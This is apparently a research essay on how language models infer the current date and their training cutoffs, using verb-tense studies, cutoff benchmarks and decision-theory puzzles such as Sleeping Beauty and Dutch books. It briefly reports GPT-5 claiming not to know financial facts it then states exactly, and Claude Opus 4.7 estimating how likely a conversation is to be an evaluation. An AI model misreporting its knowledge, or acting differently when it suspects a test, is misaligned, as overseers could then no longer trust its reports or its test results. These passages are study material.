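Van Adrichem and colleagues measured both an implicit and a stated year. For the implicit year, they gave models the opening "In [year] there" with each year from 1950 to 2050, and compared the probability of "was" and "were" as the next word with that of "is", "are" and "will". Together, these five words accounted for over 90 percent of the probability on average. A model's implicit year, or verb-tense year, is the first year for which the present and future forms are more likely than the past ones.

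They ran this task on 13 base models, which are trained on general text but not trained to converse. The models were Pythia (with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights), GPT-NeoX-20B, GPT-J-6B, OLMo-7B, Falcon-RW-7B, RedPajama-7B, OLMo2 (1 and 7 billion), Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) and Llama 3.1 8B. The verb-tense year differed from the year of the training cutoff by about 10 months on average. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was earlier in eight and was later only in OLMo2-7B. An older method, which looks for the month whose versions of documents a model predicts best, was off by 2.7 years on the same models, always too early.

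Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to nine months. More than half of that error came from OLMo2-7B, which changed tense at January 2029, five years after its data ended. The change from past to present tense also appeared with other sentences, including some where the verb came before the year.

To find the year each model would state, van Adrichem and colleagues gave it ten prompts such as "Today, the year is" and averaged its most likely answers. The base version of OLMo2-1B averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts, and gave the year it chose a probability of only about 6 percent. The base version of OLMo2-7B averaged 2016. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model on example requests with good answers, both models answered 2023 on all ten prompts, with an average probability of 60 percent for the 1B model and 53 percent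 for the 7B model. Their training data ends in December 2023.

To find out what determined the model's answer, the team repeated the fine-tuning of OLMo2-1B with altered examples. They first removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76 percent of the data. The model still settled on a single year, but the year was now 2021, with a probability of 19 percent. They then made eight versions of the examples, shifting every year in each version by a fixed amount, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The year the model gave shifted by the same amount, to within one year. Learning to follow instructions thus makes the answer consistent, and the years in the examples largely determine which year it is.

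Knowledge of events was a much poorer guide to a model's present. The team asked about 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base OLMo2 models gave the answer correct at their cutoff on only 4 percent of prompts and an older answer on 81 percent. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer more than half of the prompts and were up to date on 25 percent. The models also preferred the past tense after phrases like "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles", although those games take place in 2028.

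### Changing the date a model works with

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether changing the year in a system prompt changes both the year a model states and the year implied by its verb tenses. They fine-tuned a version of OLMo2-1B with a system prompt that gave the year as 2023, then replaced that year with each of 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the target year in 94.6 percent of cases, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the target in only 1.7 percent. Without the fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7 and 1.4 percent. The implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030, even when the prompt gave the year as 1900.

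The table shows three of the eight target years that were also tested with fine-tuning on shifted years and direct edits to the model's weights. In each pair, the first year is the stated year and the second is the verb-tense year.

| Change to OLMo2-1B | Target 1988 | Target 2029 | Target 2058 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt, after fine-tuning with such prompts | 1988 / 2022 | 2029 / 2029 | 2058 / 2030 |
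| Fine-tuning on examples with shifted years | 1988 / 2020 | 2030 / 2029 | 2058 / 2050 |
| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | 1988 / 2023 | 2029 / 2022 | 2058 / 2022 |
| Weight edit aimed at verb tense | 2023 / 1988 | 2023 / 2029 | 2023 / 2060 |

No method reliably changed both measures. Fine-tuning on shifted years came closest when the target year was a few years or decades ahead, but it left the verb-tense year near 2020 whenever the target year was in the past. Each weight edit changed the measure it was meant to change and hardly affected the other.

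In other models, accuracy did not rise steadily with size on either measure. With only a system prompt, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time, but the year implied by their verb tenses was right in 0.6, 1.1 and 53.3 percent of cases. Gemma 3 12B scored 98.6 percent on the stated year and 31.1 percent on tense, while the larger Gemma 3 27B scored 29.6 and 25.6 percent.

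Tests of the models' internal processing give a reason for the split. In OLMo2-7B, the researchers found a single direction in the model's internal activity that represents whether a year counts as past. When they replaced its value with one from a prompt containing a different year, the model's verb changed tense to match. They found nothing similar for the direct question. The parts of the computation that mattered most varied with the question's wording, so "What is the current year?" and "Current year:" did not appear to use the same mechanism.

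These results make it hard to say that such a model has one credence about the date. A system prompt can lead it to state the right year while its grammar still fits a different one. The practical harm may be smaller than the figures suggest, because the verb task uses a short, artificial sentence. A model given the date may still answer a full question correctly, though Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test this.

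### Writing dates and running dates

The verb-tense year falls near the cutoff because of the training objective. The model predicts each next token of existing documents, and its penalty, the log score, is lowest on average when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If a document has no date, the model does best by predicting as if the document's date were drawn at random from the dates when people wrote text of that kind.

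Training pushes a model's implicit date towards the distribution of dates when people wrote its training text, whereas calibration requires it to match the distribution of dates when the model runs. For users' runs, the two distributions don't overlap, because the text all dates from before the cutoff and users run the model only after its release, which comes later. A larger model or more text of the same age would only bring the implicit date closer to the dates of the text.

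The years covered by a model's training text and the years in which it runs can overlap slightly, since a model may come out in the year its data ends. In the earlier four-year example, 10 percent of runs fell in the cutoff year and 60, 25 and 5 percent in the next three. Suppose 10 percent of the text dates from the cutoff year, 20 percent from the year before, and 10 percent from each of the seven years before that. A model that used these text shares as its forecast would have a mean Brier penalty of 1.10, compared with 0.565 for the best possible forecast and 1.8 for certainty in the cutoff year. Fine-tuning a model to always answer with its cutoff year can therefore make its forecast worse, even as its answers become more consistent.

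The training text also explains why the base versions of OLMo2 stated years between 2011 and 2016 but chose verb tenses that implied 2023 or 2024. A prompt like "Today, the year is" could begin text from any period. The verb task supplies a year, so the model's choice of tense depends on whether people who mentioned that year wrote before or after it ended.

Suppose the training text runs to December 2023, and writers produce 20 sentences about each year in the year before it, 60 during the year itself, 50 in the year after and 40 in the year after that, using the past tense only once the year is over. The text then contains 80 sentences about 2022 in the present or future tense and 50 in the past tense. For 2021 the numbers are 80 and 90. The verb-tense year is therefore 2022, one year before the cutoff. All three Llama models showed the same one-year gap.

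Van Adrichem and colleagues did this kind of count on the training data of OLMo2, whose developers trained it first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, curated one. The tense of phrases like "In 2020 there was" changed at 2020 in the first collection and at 2024 in the second. The year at which the models switched tense moved from 2021 and 2022 after the first stage to 2023 and 2024 after the second.

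The earlier paper *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) found a similar lag when it asked models, including Llama 2, questions whose answers change from year to year. Llama 2's data extended to 2022, but it mostly gave answers that were correct around 2019. One likely reason is that people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so less has been written about the most recent years when training starts. Fine-tuning on answers from 2022 improved Llama 2's accuracy for that year by up to 62 percent, even when the prompt gave no date. Training can thus change which period a model treats as current, although 2022 was still a year when its training text was written.

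The gap between a model's training cutoff and its release also varies. *How stale is your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026) lists both dates for 20 models. The gap was about two months for Claude Opus 5, five for Claude Sonnet 5, eight for Llama 4 and thirteen for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers had published cutoffs for only ten of the 20 models.

A model trained on text need not misjudge the date. The text includes articles about earlier models, with their cutoffs, release dates and retirements, and a model could use these to estimate r. But it would have to apply that knowledge to itself, and training it to predict old documents doesn't reward it for doing so.

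### Where models place their own cutoffs

To estimate the date this way, a model needs a figure for when its training data ends. *LLMLagBench* compares three cutoffs for each model: the one its developer states, the one the model gives, and one estimated from the model's answers to 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events between 2021 and 2025. Another model grades the answers, and a statistical procedure searches for dates at which the scores suddenly drop.

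| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Drops in knowledge of news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
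| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

The benchmark covers 23 models whose developers state a cutoff. Seventeen gave an earlier date than the developer did, six gave the same month, and none gave a later one. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a date nine months early, although it could answer some questions about events up to December 2024. It declined 95 percent of questions about later events.

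*LLMLagBench* suggests that developers may have trained some models to make cautious claims about their knowledge, or that the models can't accurately assess their own training data. Another possibility is that models repeat what they have read about older models. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, answered September 2021, which is the cutoff OpenAI states for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Whatever the cause, a model that places its cutoff too early will also estimate too early a present date, even if it allows the right amount of time for deployment.

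Outsiders can use such answers to study how companies train models. Shankar (2026) does this in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* by scoring Claude and GPT models on questions about dates and their own identity, but warns that little public information is available to check the estimates.

### Knowing a fact and claiming to know it

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in finance, where researchers often test a model's forecasts on past periods, a method called backtesting. The test fails if the model already knows the outcomes, so some researchers ask the model what it knows or tell it to answer as if the date were earlier.

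The team's benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. The model first picks the right value from a short list. In a separate prompt, it picks a value and says whether it knows the value or is guessing. In another, Qian and colleagues tell the model to assume that today is the last day of the month before the fact. They measured knowledge on 1,340 facts, leaving out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would score about 27 percent.

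| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Claims to know when predicting, without and with a past date | Accuracy when predicting, without and with a past date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 39%, 1% | 76%, 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 37%, 46% | 44%, 43% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 33%, 4% | 43%, 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 63%, 0% | 41%, 41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 63%, 53% | 31%, 35% |
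| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 68%, 45% | 38%, 41% |

GPT-5 gave the correct answer for 61 percent of the facts it claimed not to know. In one case it denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then "guessed" the exact figure, $55.51. When told that the date was December 31, 2020, it gave the same price as a prediction. Giving GPT-5 a past date nearly eliminated its claims to know the outcomes but barely changed its accuracy.

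This resembles the result for verb tense. In both studies, a date in the prompt mainly changed the model's statements about its position in time and had much less effect on the rest of its output. However, the two tests measure different things, because a model given one of FinDendro's past dates has to ignore knowledge it has, while a model given the correct date in ordinary use has to allow for events it has not read about.

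The models in FinDendro were better at stating their cutoffs than most of those in *LLMLagBench*. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B gave the same month as their developers, and GPT-5 said October 2024, one month later than OpenAI's stated cutoff. But a correct cutoff did not always show where useful knowledge ended. On FinDendro's financial facts, Llama 3.3 70B fell to roughly chance after the middle of 2021, yet it claimed to know facts up to early 2023. *LLMLagBench* found that the same model could answer questions about general news up to September 2023, so the boundary depends on the kind of fact. It also depends on the threshold. A different threshold widened the gap between the end of GPT-4o's knowledge and the end of its claims from one quarter of a year to six.

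### A month without a year

People usually take "in December" to mean the most recent December or the next one, depending on the tense. The forum post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* reports that language models often choose a much earlier one. When the poster asked GPT-4.1 the question in the title and requested a one-word answer, the most likely answer was "Yes". GPT-4.1 also answered that mammoths were still alive in December and that Adolf Hitler ruled Germany on the 7th of December.

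The poster saw similar answers from GPT-4o, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude and Gemini, but did few systematic comparisons. GPT-4o interpreted the month the way a person would more often than GPT-4.1 did. GPT-5 did so less often, but it was more likely to reply "Unclear" or "Year?", which is a better response to an ambiguous question.

One hypothesis in the post is that training text often lacks a date. When someone writes "in June" on a forum, readers at the time know which June it is, but a model trained on the comment years later may be unable to identify the year. This hypothesis fits the difference between writing dates and running dates, but the poster notes that it does not explain why older models made the mistake less often.

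Other explanations are at least as plausible for some of the examples. Commenters pointed out that requiring a one-word answer prevents the model from asking which year the user means, and that a question about Germany on the 7th of December resembles one from a history exam. When the poster changed the 7th to the 12th, GPT-4.1's chance of answering that Nazis ruled Germany fell from 100 to 20 percent. The model seems to have inferred the year from the day, since the attack on Pearl Harbor took place on the 7th of December 1941.

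A commenter who tried the questions on Claude's website could not reproduce the errors with Claude Sonnet 4. The poster had used the model without a system prompt, whereas the website's prompt includes the date. This suggests that stating the current date can help a model resolve an incomplete date, although the comparison was not controlled, because the website's prompt also contains much else.

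### Adding deployment time to the cutoff

When explaining their answers, some models allow for the time between training and use. In March 2026 the software company Opper asked ten models *what year is it ?* and offered four choices, 2024 to 2027. Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Large, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 chose 2024. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 397B chose 2025, and both mentioned typical deployment times. o3, Sonar Reasoning Pro and GPT-5 chose 2026. o3 cited a date in its context, Sonar Reasoning Pro cited search results, and GPT-5 gave no source.

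This is weak evidence, with one answer per model and no control over what each model received. Still, some errors are clear without statistics. Qwen 3.5 came out in February 2026, so the public could not have used it in 2025.

In May 2026, a second Opper session, *What year is it today?*, let six models respond to each other. GPT-5.5 answered 2026 and cited a date in its context. Ministral 3 8B first answered 2024, then switched to 2026 after reading GPT-5.5's answer. Kimi K2.6 declined to name a year. GLM 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 2024, and Gemini attributed this to its "system environment". Gemini 3.1 Pro's training data runs to January 2025, so it could not have been running in 2024. Gemini 3's answer in Karpathy's test was impossible for the same reason.

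Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly concluded that the year was most likely 2025. It reasoned that its training data reached into 2025 and that companies usually keep models in service for a year or more after the cutoff. The method is sound, but according to a system prompt that the model described that month, its data ran to the end of January 2026. With the right cutoff, it could have ruled out 2025. Adding deployment time to a cutoff that is a year too early can give the same answer as ignoring deployment time.

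### Models reasoning about which run they are in

In two blog posts from May 2026, Steve Phelps asked models to reason about their own situation. Each result comes from a single transcript, so it shows what a model can produce but not how often it would.

In the second post, *What LLM models speculate about themselves*, Phelps asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 (both on Claude's website and in Claude Code) to treat the conversation as their only sample of the world since their training and to list what they could infer from it. All of them took the date, May 9, 2026, from their prompts. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 subtracted its cutoff from that date and concluded that about four months had passed.

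The models differed in how far they trusted the date. GPT-5.5 was very confident that the system gave the date as May 9, which is a claim about the prompt. On the website, Opus 4.7 distinguished between what the prompt gave as the date and whether that date was correct. It was less confident that the date was correct, because a test could use a frozen or invented one. It named the date as what it would most like to check, since most of its other conclusions also depended on trusting the prompt.

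In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 also found a Linux version number higher than any it recognized. It took this as evidence that Linux had reached version 7, but with only medium confidence because the number might have been specific to that computer. This is more reasonable than replacing an unfamiliar version number with an older one, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did.

Phelps's first post, *Can Anthropic's Models Reason Anthropically*, concerns a different self-locating question. He asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely it was that their conversation was part of an evaluation, and it answered 0.35. He then asked what it would conclude if it weighted the two possibilities by the number of runs of each, which he described as SIA-style reasoning.

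The model guessed that prompts of this general kind occur 1,000 to 100,000 times a year in evaluations and 10 to 100 times a year in ordinary use. It took the ratio to be about 1,000 to 1, which gives a credence of 0.999 that the prompt came from an evaluation. It then rejected the reference class behind this figure because the class included every prompt of that kind, regardless of the rest of the context. After narrowing the class to runs with a similar context, it put the credence between 0.45 and 0.55. It settled on 0.45 and wrote that 0.35 had been too low.

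Narrowing the class was right, since a run on a different context cannot be the present one. But the label SIA is misleading here, because the model was estimating how many runs of each kind take place in one deployment history, and within a single history SSA and SIA give the same answer if both use the same runs. The figure of 0.999 was too high because the model left out evidence in the context.

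The numbers are also less precise than they look. The model's ranges allow any ratio from 10 to 1 to 10,000 to 1, so the first calculation could have given anything from 0.91 to 0.9999. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 drops to a credence of 0.45 only if the rest of the context is about 1,200 times as common in ordinary use as in evaluations. The model didn't estimate that factor and said only that the two kinds of run would be much closer in number. Its final figure may depend more on its first answer than on the calculation. Phelps had also invited it to admit that it had been over- or underconfident.

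Phelps sees this as a model finding a flaw in its own reasoning. That may be right, but checking whether such credences are calibrated would require many conversations of known origin.

In another conversation in the same post, Opus 4.7 produced a small Doomsday argument about AI. It wrote that under SSA, being among the first capable language models is mild evidence that not many more will run, or that progress will slow sooner than expected. It also called the argument suspect.

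### Models from late 2026

The controlled tests mostly cover older models. The newest models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested are from the Qwen3.5 family, released in early 2026, and the strongest model in FinDendro is GPT-5, released in 2025. The error rates in these tests may not hold for models released in autumn 2026.

In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) reports quick experiments from December on the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without a system prompt. The models could identify their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own general ability, and recent models tended to underestimate their ability. Variengien suggests that a model's beliefs about itself may come more from text about earlier models than from its own performance.

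These experiments tested beliefs about identity, which are relevant to the date because a model that mistakes itself for an older version will probably also place itself too early in time. Variengien then let the models search the web and write code to test their own abilities. The models changed their beliefs about their identity very little, and most of the change came from working out their training cutoff and inferring that they must be a model released after it.

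## Acting without knowing the date

A model that is unsure of the date may have to decide whether to trust a price it remembers, book a meeting or search the web. Philosophers often use choices, especially bets, to measure credences. Someone who will pay up to 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains seems to have a credence of 70 percent in rain. This works if she buys one ticket. But a model that doesn't know the date faces the same choice in every run on the same context, so the price it will pay depends on the number of bets as well as on its credence.

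Suppose, as before, that a deployment is equally likely to be Short (12 months) or Long (36 months). Before release, an employee agrees to buy one ticket in each month of service, and each ticket pays 1 if the deployment is Long. At a price of 0.70, she loses 8.4 on 12 tickets in Short and gains 10.8 on 36 tickets in Long, for an expected gain of 1.2. Her credence in Long is only 50 percent, but she should accept any price below 0.75 because she buys more tickets if the deployment is Long. A model that pays up to 0.75 in each run might have a credence of 75 percent in Long, or it might have a credence of 50 percent and be allowing for the extra tickets bought in Long.

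### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver in a bar at night, planning his trip home. He has to take the second highway exit to get home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and he knows he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

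His plan must therefore be the same for both intersections. If he plans to exit, he will exit at the first and get 0, so he should plan to continue and get 1. But when he reaches an intersection, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4, or 2. He seems to have a reason to abandon his plan, although he has learned nothing unexpected and still wants the same things. The reasoning is then circular, because if he is the kind of driver who exits, he would have left at the first intersection, so this must be the first and he should continue.

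He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is

p² + 4p(1 − p),

which is highest when he exits with probability 1/3. It is then 4/3. At an intersection, he should be 60 percent confident that it is the first, since he reaches the second only two thirds as often. If he now recalculates, assuming that his new choice will also apply at any later intersection, he will want to exit with probability 2/3. The only plan that survives this recalculation is to exit with probability 5/9, but from the bar that plan is worth only about 1.19.

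Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no inconsistency, because the driver controls only what he does at the present intersection and must treat what he does at the other as fixed. If he exits with probability 1/3 at the other intersection, exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4, or 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the best plan.

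In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, their reply to critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when the same circumstances will lead him to the same thought again. They conclude that there are several reasonable ways to analyse the example, and that decision theory alone gives no basis for choosing between them.

The two ways of looking at the driver's choice correspond to an act, which is what a model does in one run, and a policy, which is a rule for what it does in every run on a given context. A run can't set the policy for other runs because it doesn't change the weights, but the developer can set the policy through training. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation of such problems that fits this arrangement well. In it, the decision maker is an organisation whose agents share its interests and act at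 different times on the same instructions.

### A ticket that pays if it is early

Causal decision theory recommends the act whose effects one expects to be best. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the best expected outcome, given that one has chosen it. They usually agree, but they can disagree when an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause. A model's choice in one run has no effect on its choices in other runs on the same context, but it is strong evidence of what those choices are.

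Suppose that once a month, in an undated run, someone offers the model a ticket that pays 1 if the present date is in the first 12 months of service. Each ticket's price is x, and the developer receives all gains and bears all losses. If the model always buys, the developer nets 12 − 12x in Short, where all 12 tickets win, and 12 − 36x in Long, where only 12 of the 36 tickets win. The average is 12 − 24x, so the best policy is to buy at any price below 0.5.

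| | Expected gain from buying, as calculated in a run | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder, causal | 1/2 − x | 0.50 |
| Halfer, evidential | 1/2 × (12 − 12x) + 1/2 × (12 − 36x) | 0.50 |
| Halfer, causal | 2/3 − x | 0.67 |
| Thirder, evidential | 1/4 × (12 − 12x) + 3/4 × (12 − 36x) | 0.40 |

A causal reasoner considers only the present ticket, so only its credence that the date is early matters. An evidential reasoner treats its choice as evidence that it buys every ticket, so it compares the totals for Short and Long. To reach the best policy, a reasoner must count the extra tickets in Long exactly once. A thirder counts them in its credences, and an evidential reasoner counts them in its payoffs. A thirder who reasons evidentially therefore counts them twice, and a halfer who reasons causally doesn't count them at all.

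These mistakes cost money. At a price of 0.6, the causal halfer buys every ticket, gaining 4.8 in Short and losing 9.6 in Long, for an average loss of 2.4. At a price of 0.45, the evidential thirder refuses every ticket, although buying them would gain 1.2 on average.

### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one by one, although together they guarantee a loss. In 2004 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock constructed one against halfers. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes the bets. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a bet that returns 30 if the coin lands Tails. At each waking, she pays 10 for a bet that returns 20 if it landed Heads. A halfer considers each bet fair. After Heads she loses 15 and gains 10, and after Tails she gains 15 and loses 10 twice, so she is 5 worse off either way.

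The same thing could happen in the deployment. Before release, the developer pays 12 for a ticket that returns 24 if the deployment is Long. The undated model then pays 0.5 each month for a ticket that returns 1 if the deployment is Short. The developer loses 6 overall, whether the deployment is Short or Long.

Halfers can answer Hitchcock with a point that Frank Arntzenius made in 2002. A halfer who uses evidential decision theory assumes that if she accepts the bet on waking, she accepts it on both days after Tails. She therefore compares a gain of 10 on Heads with a loss of 20 on Tails, and refuses, although her credence in Heads is 1/2. Her betting odds differ from her degree of belief, so the odds she should accept don't show what she should believe. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers on similar grounds, arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for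 this problem.

*Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* argues that a halfer who accepts such bets need not be irrational. A parallel case is the prisoner's dilemma played by two people who think exactly alike. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, so causal reasoning leads both to betray, and both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. People who defend causal reasoning there already accept that rational choices can together produce a bad result. This defends the halfer's credences, but a developer would still want to avoid the losses.

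The philosopher Ray Briggs proved in 2010 that causal thirders and evidential halfers are immune to Dutch books, and constructed a Dutch book against evidential thirders. In the deployment, an evidential thirder would pay up to 0.9 for a monthly ticket that returns 1 if the deployment is Long. At that price, it would gain a total of 3.6 in Long and lose 10.8 in Short. If the developer had also paid 7.2 before release for a ticket that returned 14.4 in Short, the bets together would lose 3.6 in both cases.

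A Dutch book shows a fault in someone's reasoning only if the offers don't depend on information she lacks. In Hitchcock's example, Beauty is a thirder. She pays 15 on Sunday for a bet that returns 30 on Heads, and 20 on Monday for one that returns 30 on Tails, so she loses 5 either way. But this works only if the bookmaker never offers the second bet on Tuesday. If Beauty knows that, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, and she should refuse. For a language model, the offer is part of the context. If a program offers a bet only in the first year, and the model knows this, it can infer from the offer that it is still the first year.

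*Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) questions these arguments' shared assumption that Beauty should maximise her expected winnings. She could instead follow the Kelly criterion and maximise the expected logarithm of her wealth, which suits bets whose gains and losses compound. Suppose that at every waking she must divide all her money between Heads and Tails at even odds. She should put a third of it on Heads, because after Tails she bets twice, and the share she puts on Tails multiplies her wealth both times. The Kelly criterion therefore also gives the thirder's odds.

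### Similar choices in different contexts

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking, but language models often receive contexts that differ only in ways irrelevant to the choice, such as "What year is it?" and "Which year is it?" Conitzer shows that evidential reasoners, including halfers, are open to a Dutch book in such cases.

In his example, Beauty wakes on both days. One coin determines whether her room on Monday is white or black, and a second determines whether her room on Tuesday is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. If she wakes in a white room, three possibilities are equally likely: it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be grey, it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be black, or it is Tuesday and Monday's room was black. The second coin landed Opposite in two of these three cases, so her credence in Opposite is 2/3, whether she is a halfer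 or a thirder.

Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin lands Grey. In each white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if it lands Opposite. If she takes every bet, she loses 2 whatever happens. A causal reasoner refuses the bet in the white room, because its expected return is only 2/3 × 33, or 22. An evidential reasoner assumes that she would make the same choice in a black room, and calculates

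2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4,

so she accepts.

She goes wrong because she counts black rooms selectively. Being in a white room rules out the case where her only coloured room is black, which is the case where betting in a black room loses money. Planning in advance avoids the mistake because, before the experiment begins, always taking the second bet has an expected loss of 3.

An evidential reasoner could avoid this problem by treating her choices in differently coloured rooms as unrelated. Conitzer considers this unreasonable unless she has reason to think that colour affects her decisions. It would be just as odd for a model to treat its choices as independent because one prompt says "What" and another says "Which". For a model that chooses one act at a time, combining the thirder's credences with causal reasoning is therefore safer than combining the halfer's with evidential reasoning.

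Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves a more general result about additive problems, in which the effects of separate choices on the payoff add up and no choice changes how many times Beauty wakes or what she knows at later wakings. In these problems, a causal thirder who follows her reasoning at each waking gets the highest expected total, even if her information differs between wakings. A causal halfer sometimes gets less. The ticket example is additive, as are most cases in which a model answers unrelated users. The driver's problem isn't, because exiting at the first intersection prevents him from reaching the second.

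Outside additive problems, a good payoff can be a poor sign of good credences. In another of Conitzer's examples, which has no coin toss, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. Nobody disputes her credences about the day. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. She assumes that her choices at the other two wakings match each other. Either way, pressing Right now earns her $100 more. A causal reasoner therefore presses Right every time and receives $100, when pressing Left every time would have earned $200.

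Conitzer then adds a 1 percent chance that Beauty is in a different game, which pays $100 for each press of Left. If she mistakenly thinks this chance is 99 percent, she presses Left and earns more in the original game than someone with accurate credences, but her higher payoff doesn't make her belief reasonable. Coordination problems like this could arise when many copies of a model work on one task and a single web search would serve them all. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) tries to solve such problems by changing how the agent assigns credences, and considers theories that assign them to its future actions as well as its present situation.

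### Choosing a policy without self-locating credences

If causal thirders and evidential halfers buy the same tickets, perhaps a developer doesn't need to know which of them has the right credences. Armstrong (2011) takes this approach in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. In his theory, the agent follows the policy with the best expected result, calculated from the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, the agent's goals and the fact that identical copies choose alike. In the ticket example, the calculation is 12 − 24x, which includes no credence about the present date.

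This works particularly well for language models. One objection is that a person on waking can't control what she does at other wakings, so she has no reason to choose as if she could. Armstrong replies that agents can commit themselves in advance. A developer commits a model in advance by training it, and does so before release, when both sides of the Sleeping Beauty dispute agree on the probabilities. The approach also handles Conitzer's coloured rooms correctly if the policy covers all the rooms.

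Armstrong uses what he calls self-confirming linkings to extend the theory to agents that aren't identical. A linking is a restriction on the combinations of choices that several agents could make, such as "we will both choose the same". It is self-confirming if it comes true whenever all the agents believe it. An agent that follows his theory adopts such a linking with any other agent that would do the same, then maximises its expected utility given the linking. Two versions of a model could coordinate this way without communicating, though Armstrong leaves open how agents with different interests should divide the gains.

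The theory also shows how much the answer depends on the agent's goals. In Armstrong's main example, each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed Tails. If she cares about the total gain, she should pay up to £2/3, like a thirder. If she cares about the average gain of her waking selves, she should pay only up to £1/2, like a halfer.

In the deployment, a developer maximizing the average gain per ticket would buy at prices up to 2/3, because the average gives the 12 tickets in Short as much weight as the 36 in Long. If the developer also includes 120 unrelated transactions with no gain or loss in the average, the highest price falls to about 0.52, and with many more it approaches 0.5. Armstrong finds the same pattern for his coupon and compares it to how widening the reference class brings SSA closer to SIA. A developer has good reason to use the total instead,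 because an average that changes with unrelated transactions is a poor guide to spending money.

However, users also ask models for probabilities, and Armstrong's approach can treat giving one as another act. If users in undated runs rely on the model's answer when buying tickets with their own money, their total gain is highest when the model gives the first 12 months a probability of 1/2. Minimising total inaccuracy gives the same figure.

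A number for Long is harder to find this way. The most useful figure is 3/4 if each run leads to one bet on Long, as it was for the employee's monthly tickets, and 1/2 if the whole deployment leads to a single bet. But a user who asks how likely Long is may not be planning any bet, and wants to know what the evidence supports. Armstrong argues that probability is the wrong tool for such situations, but a developer who accepts this still has to choose a number for the model to give. His theory is therefore a good guide to action, but it doesn't fully explain how to answer questions about probability.

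### Guessing, giving a range or looking the date up

Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver has no help keeping track of where he is, and they set aside the question of what such help would be worth. A language model can often find the date by searching the web or running a command, so it has to decide whether knowing the date is worth the delay and expense.

Let p be the model's credence in the most likely year, L the cost of a wrong year and c the cost of looking the date up. If looking it up always works, the model should do so when

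c < (1 − p) × L.

If the result is wrong with probability e, the right-hand side becomes (1 − p − e) × L. L depends on the task. If a user wants a poem about the sea, the year makes no difference, so L is zero and even a quick search is wasted. If the user wants to know which tax rules apply, L may be large.

The model can also state a range of years. Suppose the range contains the true year with probability q, and its vagueness causes the user a loss of r, such as time spent checking a calendar. The expected loss is then r + (1 − q) × L, so a range is better than a single guess when r < (q − p) × L. Looking the date up is better than both when c is also less than r + (1 − q) × L.

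In the earlier four-year example, the shares of runs were 10, 60, 25 and 5 percent, starting with the cutoff year. Suppose a wrong year wastes ten minutes of the user's time and a range wastes one minute.

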